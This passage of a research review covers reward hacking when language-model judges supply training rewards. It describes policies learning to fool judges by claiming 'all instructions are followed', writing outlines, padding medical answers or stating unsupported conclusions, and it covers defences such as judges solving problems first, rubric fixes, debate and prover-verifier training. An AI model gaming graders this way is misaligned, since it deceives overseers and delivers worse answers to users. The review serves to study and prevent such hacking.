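All the judges accepted more of the wrong answers after training, but the increase was much smaller for Llama than for the Qwen models. The panel accepted an answer only if all three members did, but it still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, only slightly fewer than Llama alone. The average over three runs was higher, at 65%.

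If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 ≈ 47% of wrong answers after training. The measured rate was only 8 points higher. Before training, the same calculation gives 24%, but the measured rate was 44%. Correlated mistakes therefore made the panel much weaker at the start, but by the end the main problem was how many wrong answers the judges accepted individually.

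Zhou then used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward. On the 128-question set, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Training against the three judges evidently produced mistakes that a fourth was also more likely to accept, although it came from the same family as one of the three.

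Zhou's explanation is that the judges respond to a shared signal s, which stands for how plausible a wrong answer looks. Judge i accepts it with probability qᵢ(s). The argument assumes that this probability never falls as s rises, and that the judges' verdicts are independent once s is fixed. The panel's false-positive rate is then at least the product of its members' rates:

$$f_{\text{panel}}=\operatorname{mean}_s\big(q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\big)\ \ge\ f_1 f_2 f_3.$$

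Here fᵢ is judge i's own false-positive rate, the average of qᵢ(s) over the wrong answers.

The inequality holds because the same highly plausible answers tend to fool every judge. The same assumptions also imply that a more plausible mistake is at least as likely to pass the panel as a less plausible one. This second result applies to majority voting and any other rule in which an extra vote to accept can't turn acceptance into rejection. If an answer is plausible enough that every judge almost certainly accepts it, the panel almost certainly accepts it too.

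This argument is weakest in assuming that all the judges respond to a single signal. If one judge redid the calculation and the others only read it, a more polished mistake might not look better to the judge that redid it. In Zhou's data, the judges' acceptances of wrong answers had pairwise correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, which fits a shared signal but also allows for differences between the judges. The correlations may also partly reflect questions that were hard for all of them. Other judges share mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

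### Making the judge commit to its own answer

Zhou's original prompt already told the judge to solve the problem independently, but it asked for a short reply with the score listed before the explanation, so the judge could easily give a score without working anything out. A stronger prompt told the judge to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in the 128-question test.

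Zhou then required the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two. The policy's answer remained visible, but the judge accepted it only if the final answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted in a test of this size. Llama-3.1-8B, judging in the same way, accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

The strictest version hides the policy's answer until the judge has solved the problem. With this version, Qwen3-4B accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones on the full test set, both before and after the policy's training.

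The reason is simple if the judge's answer is independent of the policy's. Suppose the policy gives a wrong answer. The judge accepts it only if it arrives at the same wrong answer, so it must have made a mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

$$f_+\le 1-\text{the judge's solving accuracy}.$$

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it could reason, so the ceiling was about 7%. Actual rates can be much lower, because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem often differ. The 71.9% false-positive rate under the stronger prompt was far above the ceiling, so those verdicts can't have come from comparing the policy's answer with an independent solution. Zhou calls this dependence on the policy's answer *anchoring*. A false-positive rate above the ceiling indicates anchoring, so detecting it requires only that rate and the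 judge's solving accuracy.

Zhou also tested the method as a reward by repeating the training with the judge solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so these short runs show that the change prevented hacking, but not that it helps a policy learn.

Zheng and colleagues had tried similar repairs three years earlier, in a much smaller test with 10 mathematics questions and 20 verdicts. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. This fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it generated its answer separately and then received it as a reference. When GPT-4 could see the answers it was judging, it often repeated their mistakes in its own solution. It is therefore safer to hide the policy's answer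 until the judge has written its own.

### What the judge must be able to do

The ceiling is useful only if the judge can solve most of the problems. If it solves 30% of them, the formula allows a false-positive rate of up to 70%. The actual rate could approach that limit if the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes, which training might encourage by rewarding the policy for reproducing the judge's wrong answers.

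Zhou's experiment gave the judge an unusually large advantage over the policy. The two were the same model, but the policy solved about 21% of the problems without reasoning, while the judge solved about 93% with reasoning. An identical judge would not have such an advantage over a policy that already used its full ability on hard problems. How much stronger a judge needs to be is a broader question, because a judge can sometimes check a solution it could not have found.

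A judge that solves a problem incorrectly also rejects correct answers. *Variation in Verification* found that judges often write their own solutions without being told to, and that these solutions are more often wrong on harder problems. On hard problems, 39.1% of the judges' rejections of correct answers involved a mistake in the judge's own solution. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that the judges rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

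The judge also needs a final answer that it can match. Two correct essays may have little in common, so disagreement between the judge's essay and the policy's would be weak evidence about quality. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests in such cases, but has not tried it.

### Code and a second model family

Using a judge to choose among several answers can exploit the judge without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then pick one that it judged correct. Hidden tests supplied the true reward. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. With 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

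The larger Qwen3-8B had a gap of 37.8 points on the same programs, which fell to 22.7 points when it first had to sketch its own solution. The same requirement raised the 1.7B judge's gap from 58.8 to 63.7 points. Most of the 1.7B model's own solutions were wrong, so this increase is consistent with the need for a capable judge. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch gave similar results. Even the 8B judge still had a large gap, and the ceiling from the previous section doesn't strictly apply here because programs can't be matched as simply as numbers.

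The instructions also mattered. On the same programs, 16 per problem, Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate was 10.6 points below the true rate with a strict prompt and 72.2 points above it with a more lenient one.

The training experiment also worked with another model family, but less consistently. Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as policy and judge in five runs on GSM8K. In three, the judge's pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% with no significant change in accuracy, and its false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, the pass rate ended at 60% and 64%, and the false-positive rate did not rise. The five runs differed only in their random seed, so whether the policy learned to exploit the judge seems to have depended on chance.

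The hacked Gemma answers also became longer, and many more of them reached the length limit, whereas the mistakes that fooled the Qwen judge had become shorter. A check on response length would therefore have given opposite signals in the two experiments.

Zhou repeated three of the Gemma runs with a reward from Qwen3-4B, which solved each problem without seeing Gemma's answer. The reward tracked accuracy in all three. One of these seeds had not led to hacking under the ordinary judge either, so only two runs tested the fix.

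On the answers from two hacked runs, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the mistakes when it scored them directly, and at most 1% when it solved the problems first. But the ordinary judges had up to 256 tokens for a reply, while the solving judge had up to 2,048 and could reason. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the longer limit and the reasoning rather than from the judge's independence.

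### When the policy supplies its own reference

If the judge and the policy have the same ability, rewarding answers that match the judge's comes close to rewarding the policy for agreeing with itself. Majority voting rewards self-agreement directly. The policy answers a question several times, its most common answer becomes the reference, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this works only if the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt and remains so throughout training.

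Majority voting strengthens whichever answer is already most common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a drift penalty of weight β, a fully optimized update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^{1/β}, whether that answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that the probability of the policy's initially most likely answer approaches 1.

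The rewards can still be accurate at first. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly received no reward. This changes as the policy's answers converge, because the policy then gives the majority answer almost every time and is rewarded even when that answer is wrong.

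He and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on majority votes initially worked as well as training on correct answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its training reward rose.

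Another method, *self-certainty*, rewards the policy for being confident in each word it writes, without comparing answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that it led to collapse in every setting they tried. Majority voting gave lasting improvements only for a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

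Small training sets are an exception. In He and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on 128 problems or fewer remained stable for all 600 steps, while those trained on 512 or more began to hack the reward. The researchers suggest that a policy can overfit a few problems without changing much elsewhere. One policy improved on other mathematics tests after training on 32 problems, although the majority answer was wrong for nearly all of them.

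Self-grading also worked better on a task whose answers are easy to check. In Countdown, the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. He and colleagues had the policy check its own solutions without a reference. The accuracy of its rewards dropped around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting its own checks, but then recovered while the true reward kept rising. The result depended on the wording of the checking prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two prompts, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both.

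## Rubric-scored tasks: errors of the judge and gaps in the rubric

When a judge scores open-ended answers, such as medical advice, against a rubric, errors can come from the rubric as well as the judge. The judge can credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important, in which case even a judge that applies it perfectly may reward the wrong answers.

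### From criteria to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the judge's verdicts into a reward as follows:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion is true of the answer and 0 if not. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and an answer earns the points for that criterion by avoiding the fault.

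Suppose a user asks how to take iron tablets, and the rubric has four criteria:

- 5 points: says to take the tablets on an empty stomach and to avoid tea and coffee around the dose;
- 3 points: explains that vitamin C helps the body absorb iron;
- 2 points: says to leave two hours between the tablet and an antacid;
- −2 points: recommends a double dose after a missed one.

An answer that meets the first criterion and avoids the fault earns 5 + 2 = 7 of the 12 points, so its reward is 7/12 ≈ 0.58. If the judge wrongly credits the vitamin C criterion, the reward rises to 10/12 ≈ 0.83.

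In GRPO, if the judge scores an answer too high, training can reinforce it instead of discouraging it. Suppose an answer should receive 7/12 but the judge gives it 10/12, and the other seven answers in the group average 8/12. The mistake raises the answer's reward from below the group's average to above it, so its advantage becomes positive instead of negative. Fan and Yoon (2026) found in *MetaRubric* that correcting a single wrong award in a recorded training group could reverse the sign of an advantage in this way.

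Other papers combine the verdicts differently. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive weights alone, so the two rewards in the example become 5/10 and 8/10. Within one prompt, this formula only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalization cancels both changes.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used an all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if the judge credited every criterion and 0 otherwise. In the iron example, the wrong credit for vitamin C would not change this reward, because the antacid criterion is still unmet. But a wrong credit for the last missing criterion would raise it from 0 to 1. In the paper's experiments on following complex instructions, 58.1% of answers met every criterion after training with the all-or-nothing reward, compared with 53.6% for a reward based on the share of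 criteria met. The test counted only answers that met every criterion, so it favored the all-or-nothing reward.

### How much of the new credit is false

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI designed their experiment to separate the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used gpt-oss-120b, with the same training settings. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

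The panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers as the training judge, so any difference between their scores came from their verdicts. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both domains. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were false positives, which made up 10.3% of all its medical verdicts and 19.8% of all its science verdicts.

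During training, the researchers tested the policy every 25 steps on 300 prompts per domain. They looked for criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E(t)=\frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

N_t is 1 if the judge newly credits the criterion at checkpoint t, and J_t is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Both sums run over every criterion of every test prompt. If the new credits are worth 20 points and the whole panel rejects 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

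| Domain | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the credits the policy had newly gained were false. This exploitation rate is far higher than the judge's initial error rate suggests, because it covers only new credits, while the error rate covers all verdicts.

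The rate could have risen without the policy getting better at fooling the judge. It is a share, so it also rises when real improvements become rarer while the judge keeps making the same number of mistakes. That probably happened to some extent, since in the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), whose method leaves out random criteria during training, avoids this problem by measuring the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects.

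HealthBench, an outside test with rubrics written by physicians, suggests that the policy was also getting worse. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models earned more reward from the panel, but their exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

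The 7-billion-parameter policy could evidently write much of the required content but had not learned when to include it, so a lack of ability was not the main obstacle either. With the rubric in its prompt, the policy earned 0.75 from the panel before any training, whereas it never got above 0.38 without the rubric in the run with the weak judge.

The reliability of these figures depends on the panel. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per domain. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives the "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and gpt-oss-120b, the strong training judge, scored about 80 in both domains. It was therefore about as close to the experts as the panel members were, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in that judge's runs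 may have been correct. However, requiring a unanimous rejection leaves out many doubtful cases.

GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on medicine and 74.5 on science, only four to six points below gpt-oss-120b, yet training runs with the two judges differed greatly. The answers in this comparison came from older GPT-4 models, so the judges were again tested on answers that no one had optimized against them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy per setting, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs. Because panels are expensive, they also propose a warning sign based on the policy's probabilities.

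### Three ways of giving credit too easily

To find out why the training judges gave false credit, the researchers collected 53,447 cases from the four runs. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The iron rubric can illustrate the three main types.

**Partly met criteria** accounted for 36.0% of the cases. For example, an answer says to take the tablets on an empty stomach but doesn't mention tea or coffee. The judge gives all 5 points although the answer meets only half of the criterion.

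**Unstated content treated as stated** accounted for 34.6%. For example, an answer recommends taking the tablet with orange juice but doesn't say why. The judge fills in the missing explanation about vitamin C and gives the 3 points.

**Loose topical matching** accounted for 29.4%. For example, an answer tells the reader to ask a pharmacist about other medicines. The judge gives it the 2 points because this advice is related to antacids, although the answer never mentions antacids or the two-hour gap.

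The grading prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, but this was not enough to prevent the most common type of error. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Training apparently led to more errors of the same kinds. However, sorting the errors into fixed categories could have hidden finer differences between the judges.

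These errors are less bizarre than accepting a colon, but a policy can exploit them in a similar way. Advice to consult a pharmacist fits thousands of medical prompts, and a judge that matches topics loosely may credit it under many different criteria, so a policy can benefit from giving this advice without knowing the rubric.

Fan and Yoon tested more directly whether credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements and left the required content in place. The two judges then kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits, respectively.

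GPT-4o-mini's answers therefore lost only 11 percentage points more when the required content was removed than when filler was removed. Some of the original credits may have been false, with no relevant content to delete. The comparison would then understate how much the judges' decisions depend on content, but those credits would still be errors.

In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy said only that guidelines differ between regions. It did not ask the question or give a schedule, but the judge marked the criterion as met. When Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either of the two judges, the training reward rose while the score from a stronger panel fell.

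### Answers that grade themselves

Wang and colleagues built a bonus for self-praise into their CHERRL experiments, but other policies have learned to praise themselves without one. Researchers at Meta (He et al.) saw this early in their work with Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than most policies in this literature. The model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving high rewards.

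In one of their examples, a user asked for an invitation, with only five exclamation points, to a child's dragon-themed party. A policy trained with an ordinary Llama judge wrote the invitation, counted the exclamation points and then kept writing revised versions until the answer was cut off. In another, a teacher asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, and the policy followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met.

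He et al. added two criteria to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that break off. They report that this solved the problem in their experiments. Their evidence consists of example answers, so it doesn't show how common self-evaluation was before or after the change.

In *OPD Before RL*, a small Qwen policy first learned to imitate answers by a larger model that had seen the rubrics and been told to maximize its score. The policy then trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. By step 600, 75.2% of its answers contained claims of correctness or references to the rubric, as measured by a search for typical phrases.

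One task required a derivation in statistical physics. One policy described the derivation it had supposedly given, claimed to have written at least 7,000 words, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this response full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's response that wrote out actual formulas for the same task.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Most of the drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and a separate check of the quotations lowered the average by only about 0.02 more. The judge could therefore recognize many of the empty claims once it had to look for evidence.

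The false credit also removed much of the training signal. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers received full marks, so the scores could not be used to rank them.

Self-evaluation was much rarer in a second run that prepared the policy differently. Before reinforcement learning, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers at step 600, and regrading them lowered the average score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The drop was small mostly because so few answers were flagged. The other answers weren't regraded, so the result doesn't show whether they deserved their scores.

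A likely explanation is that the first policy had learned from the larger model's answers to claim success, even though the larger model had been told not to mention the rubric. Reinforcement learning then made these claims more common because the judge rewarded them. This fits the experiments with planted keywords, where a trigger's initial frequency largely determined whether it spread.

In the run without the instruction to maximize the score, the policy still learned to hack the reward by writing outlines instead of answers. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of the answers as outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The rule can also flag legitimate step-by-step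 advice, but the large drop suggests that many of these answers lacked the required content.

### Good verdicts on an incomplete rubric

A better judge can't fix a rubric that omits something important. An answer could earn all 12 points for its advice on iron tablets and also say that everyone should take iron for life. That claim is false, but no criterion covers it, so the answer keeps its perfect score.

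Mahmoud and colleagues looked for gaps in the rubrics in the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, where judge errors were less of a problem. They compared the policy's answers to 500 prompts before and after training. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

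The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table includes their ratings on HealthBench, which was not used in training.

| Quality | Medical prompts, before → after | HealthBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
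| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The policy's answers had become more complete but also much longer, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which probably made this change look worse. A reader who values thoroughness more might have preferred the trained policy more often.

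The judge's errors and the rubric's gaps both seem to have contributed to the loss of quality. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The decline was thus less than half as large with the strong judge in both domains, but even in the best run, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

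The content of the rubrics may explain the remaining decline. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a safety warning or a style feature. Only 8.6% rewarded answers for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list all the ways an answer can go wrong.

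Training raised the share of criteria of the first kind that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety warnings, from 25.6% to 60.4%, presumably because a policy can add a standard warning to almost any medical answer.

Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for including something tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come mostly from making more claims. The rating scale for factual correctness counts errors, so it penalizes a long answer even if its error rate is the same.

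These correlations don't prove that the rubrics' emphasis on inclusion caused the loss of quality, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics. The smaller decline on HealthBench, where 76.1% of the rubric weight rewards inclusion, fits that explanation. But the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so this comparison can't settle the question.

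An experiment that changed the reward provides better evidence. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same Qwen model on RubricHub's medical prompts with a different judge. After training on the usual reward, the policy's answers beat the original model's in only 10.6% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.4 without a rubric. When the reward also depended on the share of sentences in an answer that were both necessary and correct, the win rate rose to 68.0%, and the policy met about as many of the rubric's criteria as before.

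This suggests that the missing penalties caused much of the damage. However, the new reward penalized unnecessary and false sentences together, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two penalties. GPT-5.4 also used the same instructions as in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which favor concise and accurate answers, so the new reward and the test rewarded similar qualities.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported claims

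A rubric can also contain wrong criteria. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such criteria in rubrics written by language models. Each of their tasks supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion that the documents can't support, so an honest answer has to point this out.

One task requires a definite probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and contain no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model nevertheless wrote a rubric that gave full credit for an answer of 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

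The full test has four stages. A model first writes a rubric from the question and documents, without being told that the task is impossible. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one. Finally, Opus 5 acts as a reference judge and checks the high-scoring answer against a list of claims that the documents do and don't support. The rubric counts as exploited if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

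Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric writers on 150 tasks and on a stress set of 45. Six of them show the range:

| Model that wrote the rubrics | Exploited on the 150 tasks | Exploited on the stress set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |

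The first column better estimates how common the problem is on such tasks. The stress set contains tasks on which at least two of three earlier rubric writers had failed, so high rates were expected there. For three Claude models tested by type of task, the rates were 52% to 60% when the documents contained too little evidence and zero when the question rested on a false premise.

Detailed rubrics were sometimes exploited more often than a crude one. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging was exploited on 64% of the stress set, and the detailed rubrics from seven of the eleven models did worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can show an attacker exactly which unsupported claim to make. Rubrics from the other four models did better than the generic one, so detail doesn't necessarily make a rubric exploitable.

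Rubrics based directly on the lists of supported and unsupported claims were never exploited in 45 tasks. This shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these questions, but the reference judge used the same lists, so it could not have detected an error in them. Asking the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training.

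The rates also depend heavily on the reference judge. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attack answers and scores fixed and changed only the model that checked for unsupported claims. The exploitation rate was 33% with Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two models flagged every answer that Opus 5 flagged, so the models differed mainly in how strictly they applied the lists.

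Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, so it is uncertain how often one would find these loopholes during training. In a smaller test without an attacker, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 stress tasks without seeing the rubric, and a rubric written by Claude Opus was used to pick the best. None of the answers was honest on five tasks, but the answer picked was honest on all of the other 13. A policy in training doesn't see the rubric either, but it samples far more answers and learns from their scores.

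## Whether the judge must be stronger than the policy

A developer choosing a judge might look for a model stronger than the policy, but the training runs described so far fit this rule badly. A 7-billion-parameter policy fooled a judge ten times its size by writing "Thought Process:", while another policy of that size trained for 550 steps with the much smaller xVerify-3B as judge and showed no visible hacking. Part of the difficulty is that "stronger" can mean four things:

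- *solving ability*: how often the judge could solve the task itself;
- *ordinary accuracy*: how often its verdicts are right on typical answers;
- *robustness*: how rarely it accepts the wrong answers that training can lead a policy to write;
- *advantages*: what the judge has and the policy lacks, such as a reference answer, a tool or more time to think.

The judge Qwen2.5-72B was given a reference answer, could solve many of the problems, and gave verdicts on ordinary answers that closely matched people's. But it was not robust enough to reject "Thought Process:" as an answer.

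### Why a weaker judge might be enough

A judge can be far less capable than the policy when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a computer can check a proposed pair of large prime factors almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding the two primes from their product can be practically impossible. Zhou and colleagues mention factoring as an example, along with convex optimization, where a separate calculation can certify that a proposed solution is the best one.

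Most natural-language answers have no such certificate. A judge can follow a long solution step by step, but noticing a subtle mistake may be as hard as avoiding it, in which case a judge weaker than the policy needs some other advantage.

A reference answer seems to be the most useful aid for a judge. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 questions on mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one right and one wrong answer. At least two people checked every answer. Judges then graded all 2,000 answers, once with the reference and once without it.

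| Judge | Accuracy with the reference | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 93.8% | 80.2% |

With the reference, the smallest model was slightly more accurate than the largest model without it, even though the largest has more than a hundred times as many parameters. A judge must still be able to make the comparison. Llama-3.2-1B scored about 44% with or without the reference, below the 50% expected from guessing.

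Specialized training can also make up for a judge's smaller size. Multi-sub RM, the 7-billion-parameter judge that rarely accepted empty answers, scored 94.0% when given the reference, about the same as the 235-billion-parameter model.

Tools can help a weak judge by catching errors that it would miss. *T1* (2025), which studies small models that verify answers with tools, analyzes a simple case. A model gives right and wrong answers equally often, and the verifier accepts a right answer with probability q and rejects a wrong one with probability p, both above one half. The model writes N answers and submits one with the highest score. The paper proves that raising p always makes a correct submission more likely if N is at least 2. For large N, the probability approaches

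$$\frac{q}{q+(1-p)}.$$

If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, the submitted answer is right about 69% of the time. If a tool raises the rejection rate for wrong answers to 90%, the submitted answer is right 90% of the time. The theorem is about choosing among answers from a fixed model, so it doesn't cover a policy that learns to get past the tool.

### Debate and prover-verifier training

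Other proposals use strong models to make a weak judge's task easier. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two strong models argue for different answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. The judge then only has to recognize a mistake once the opponent has pointed it out.

Debate has helped weaker judges more consistently when they lacked information the debaters had than when they were only less capable. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Both weaker models and people judged more accurately after a debate than without one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit when the debaters had extra information, but mixed results when the judge had the same information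 and was only less capable. The latter situation is more common in reinforcement learning.

An opponent may also change what a policy learns. In a third 2024 study, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael found that judges became more accurate when models were trained to win debates. They found no such gain when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, a setup closer to how an ordinary judge supplies reward.

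*Prover-verifier training* improves the judge along with the policy. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues (2024) used a large model as the prover and a small one as the verifier on grade-school mathematics. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong solutions in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on solutions from both roles. Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

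This is good evidence that a small judge can keep up with a larger policy under some conditions. But the verifier kept learning from the attacks against it, using labels based on known correct answers. A frozen judge on a task without correct answers has neither benefit.

### How accurate the judge has to be

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a judge's accuracy on their benchmark predicts how useful it is in training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath-103K, a large set of mathematics problems, with 16 answers per question. Each run used a different judge, which had the reference answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

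| Training judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | J on VerifyBench | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Better |

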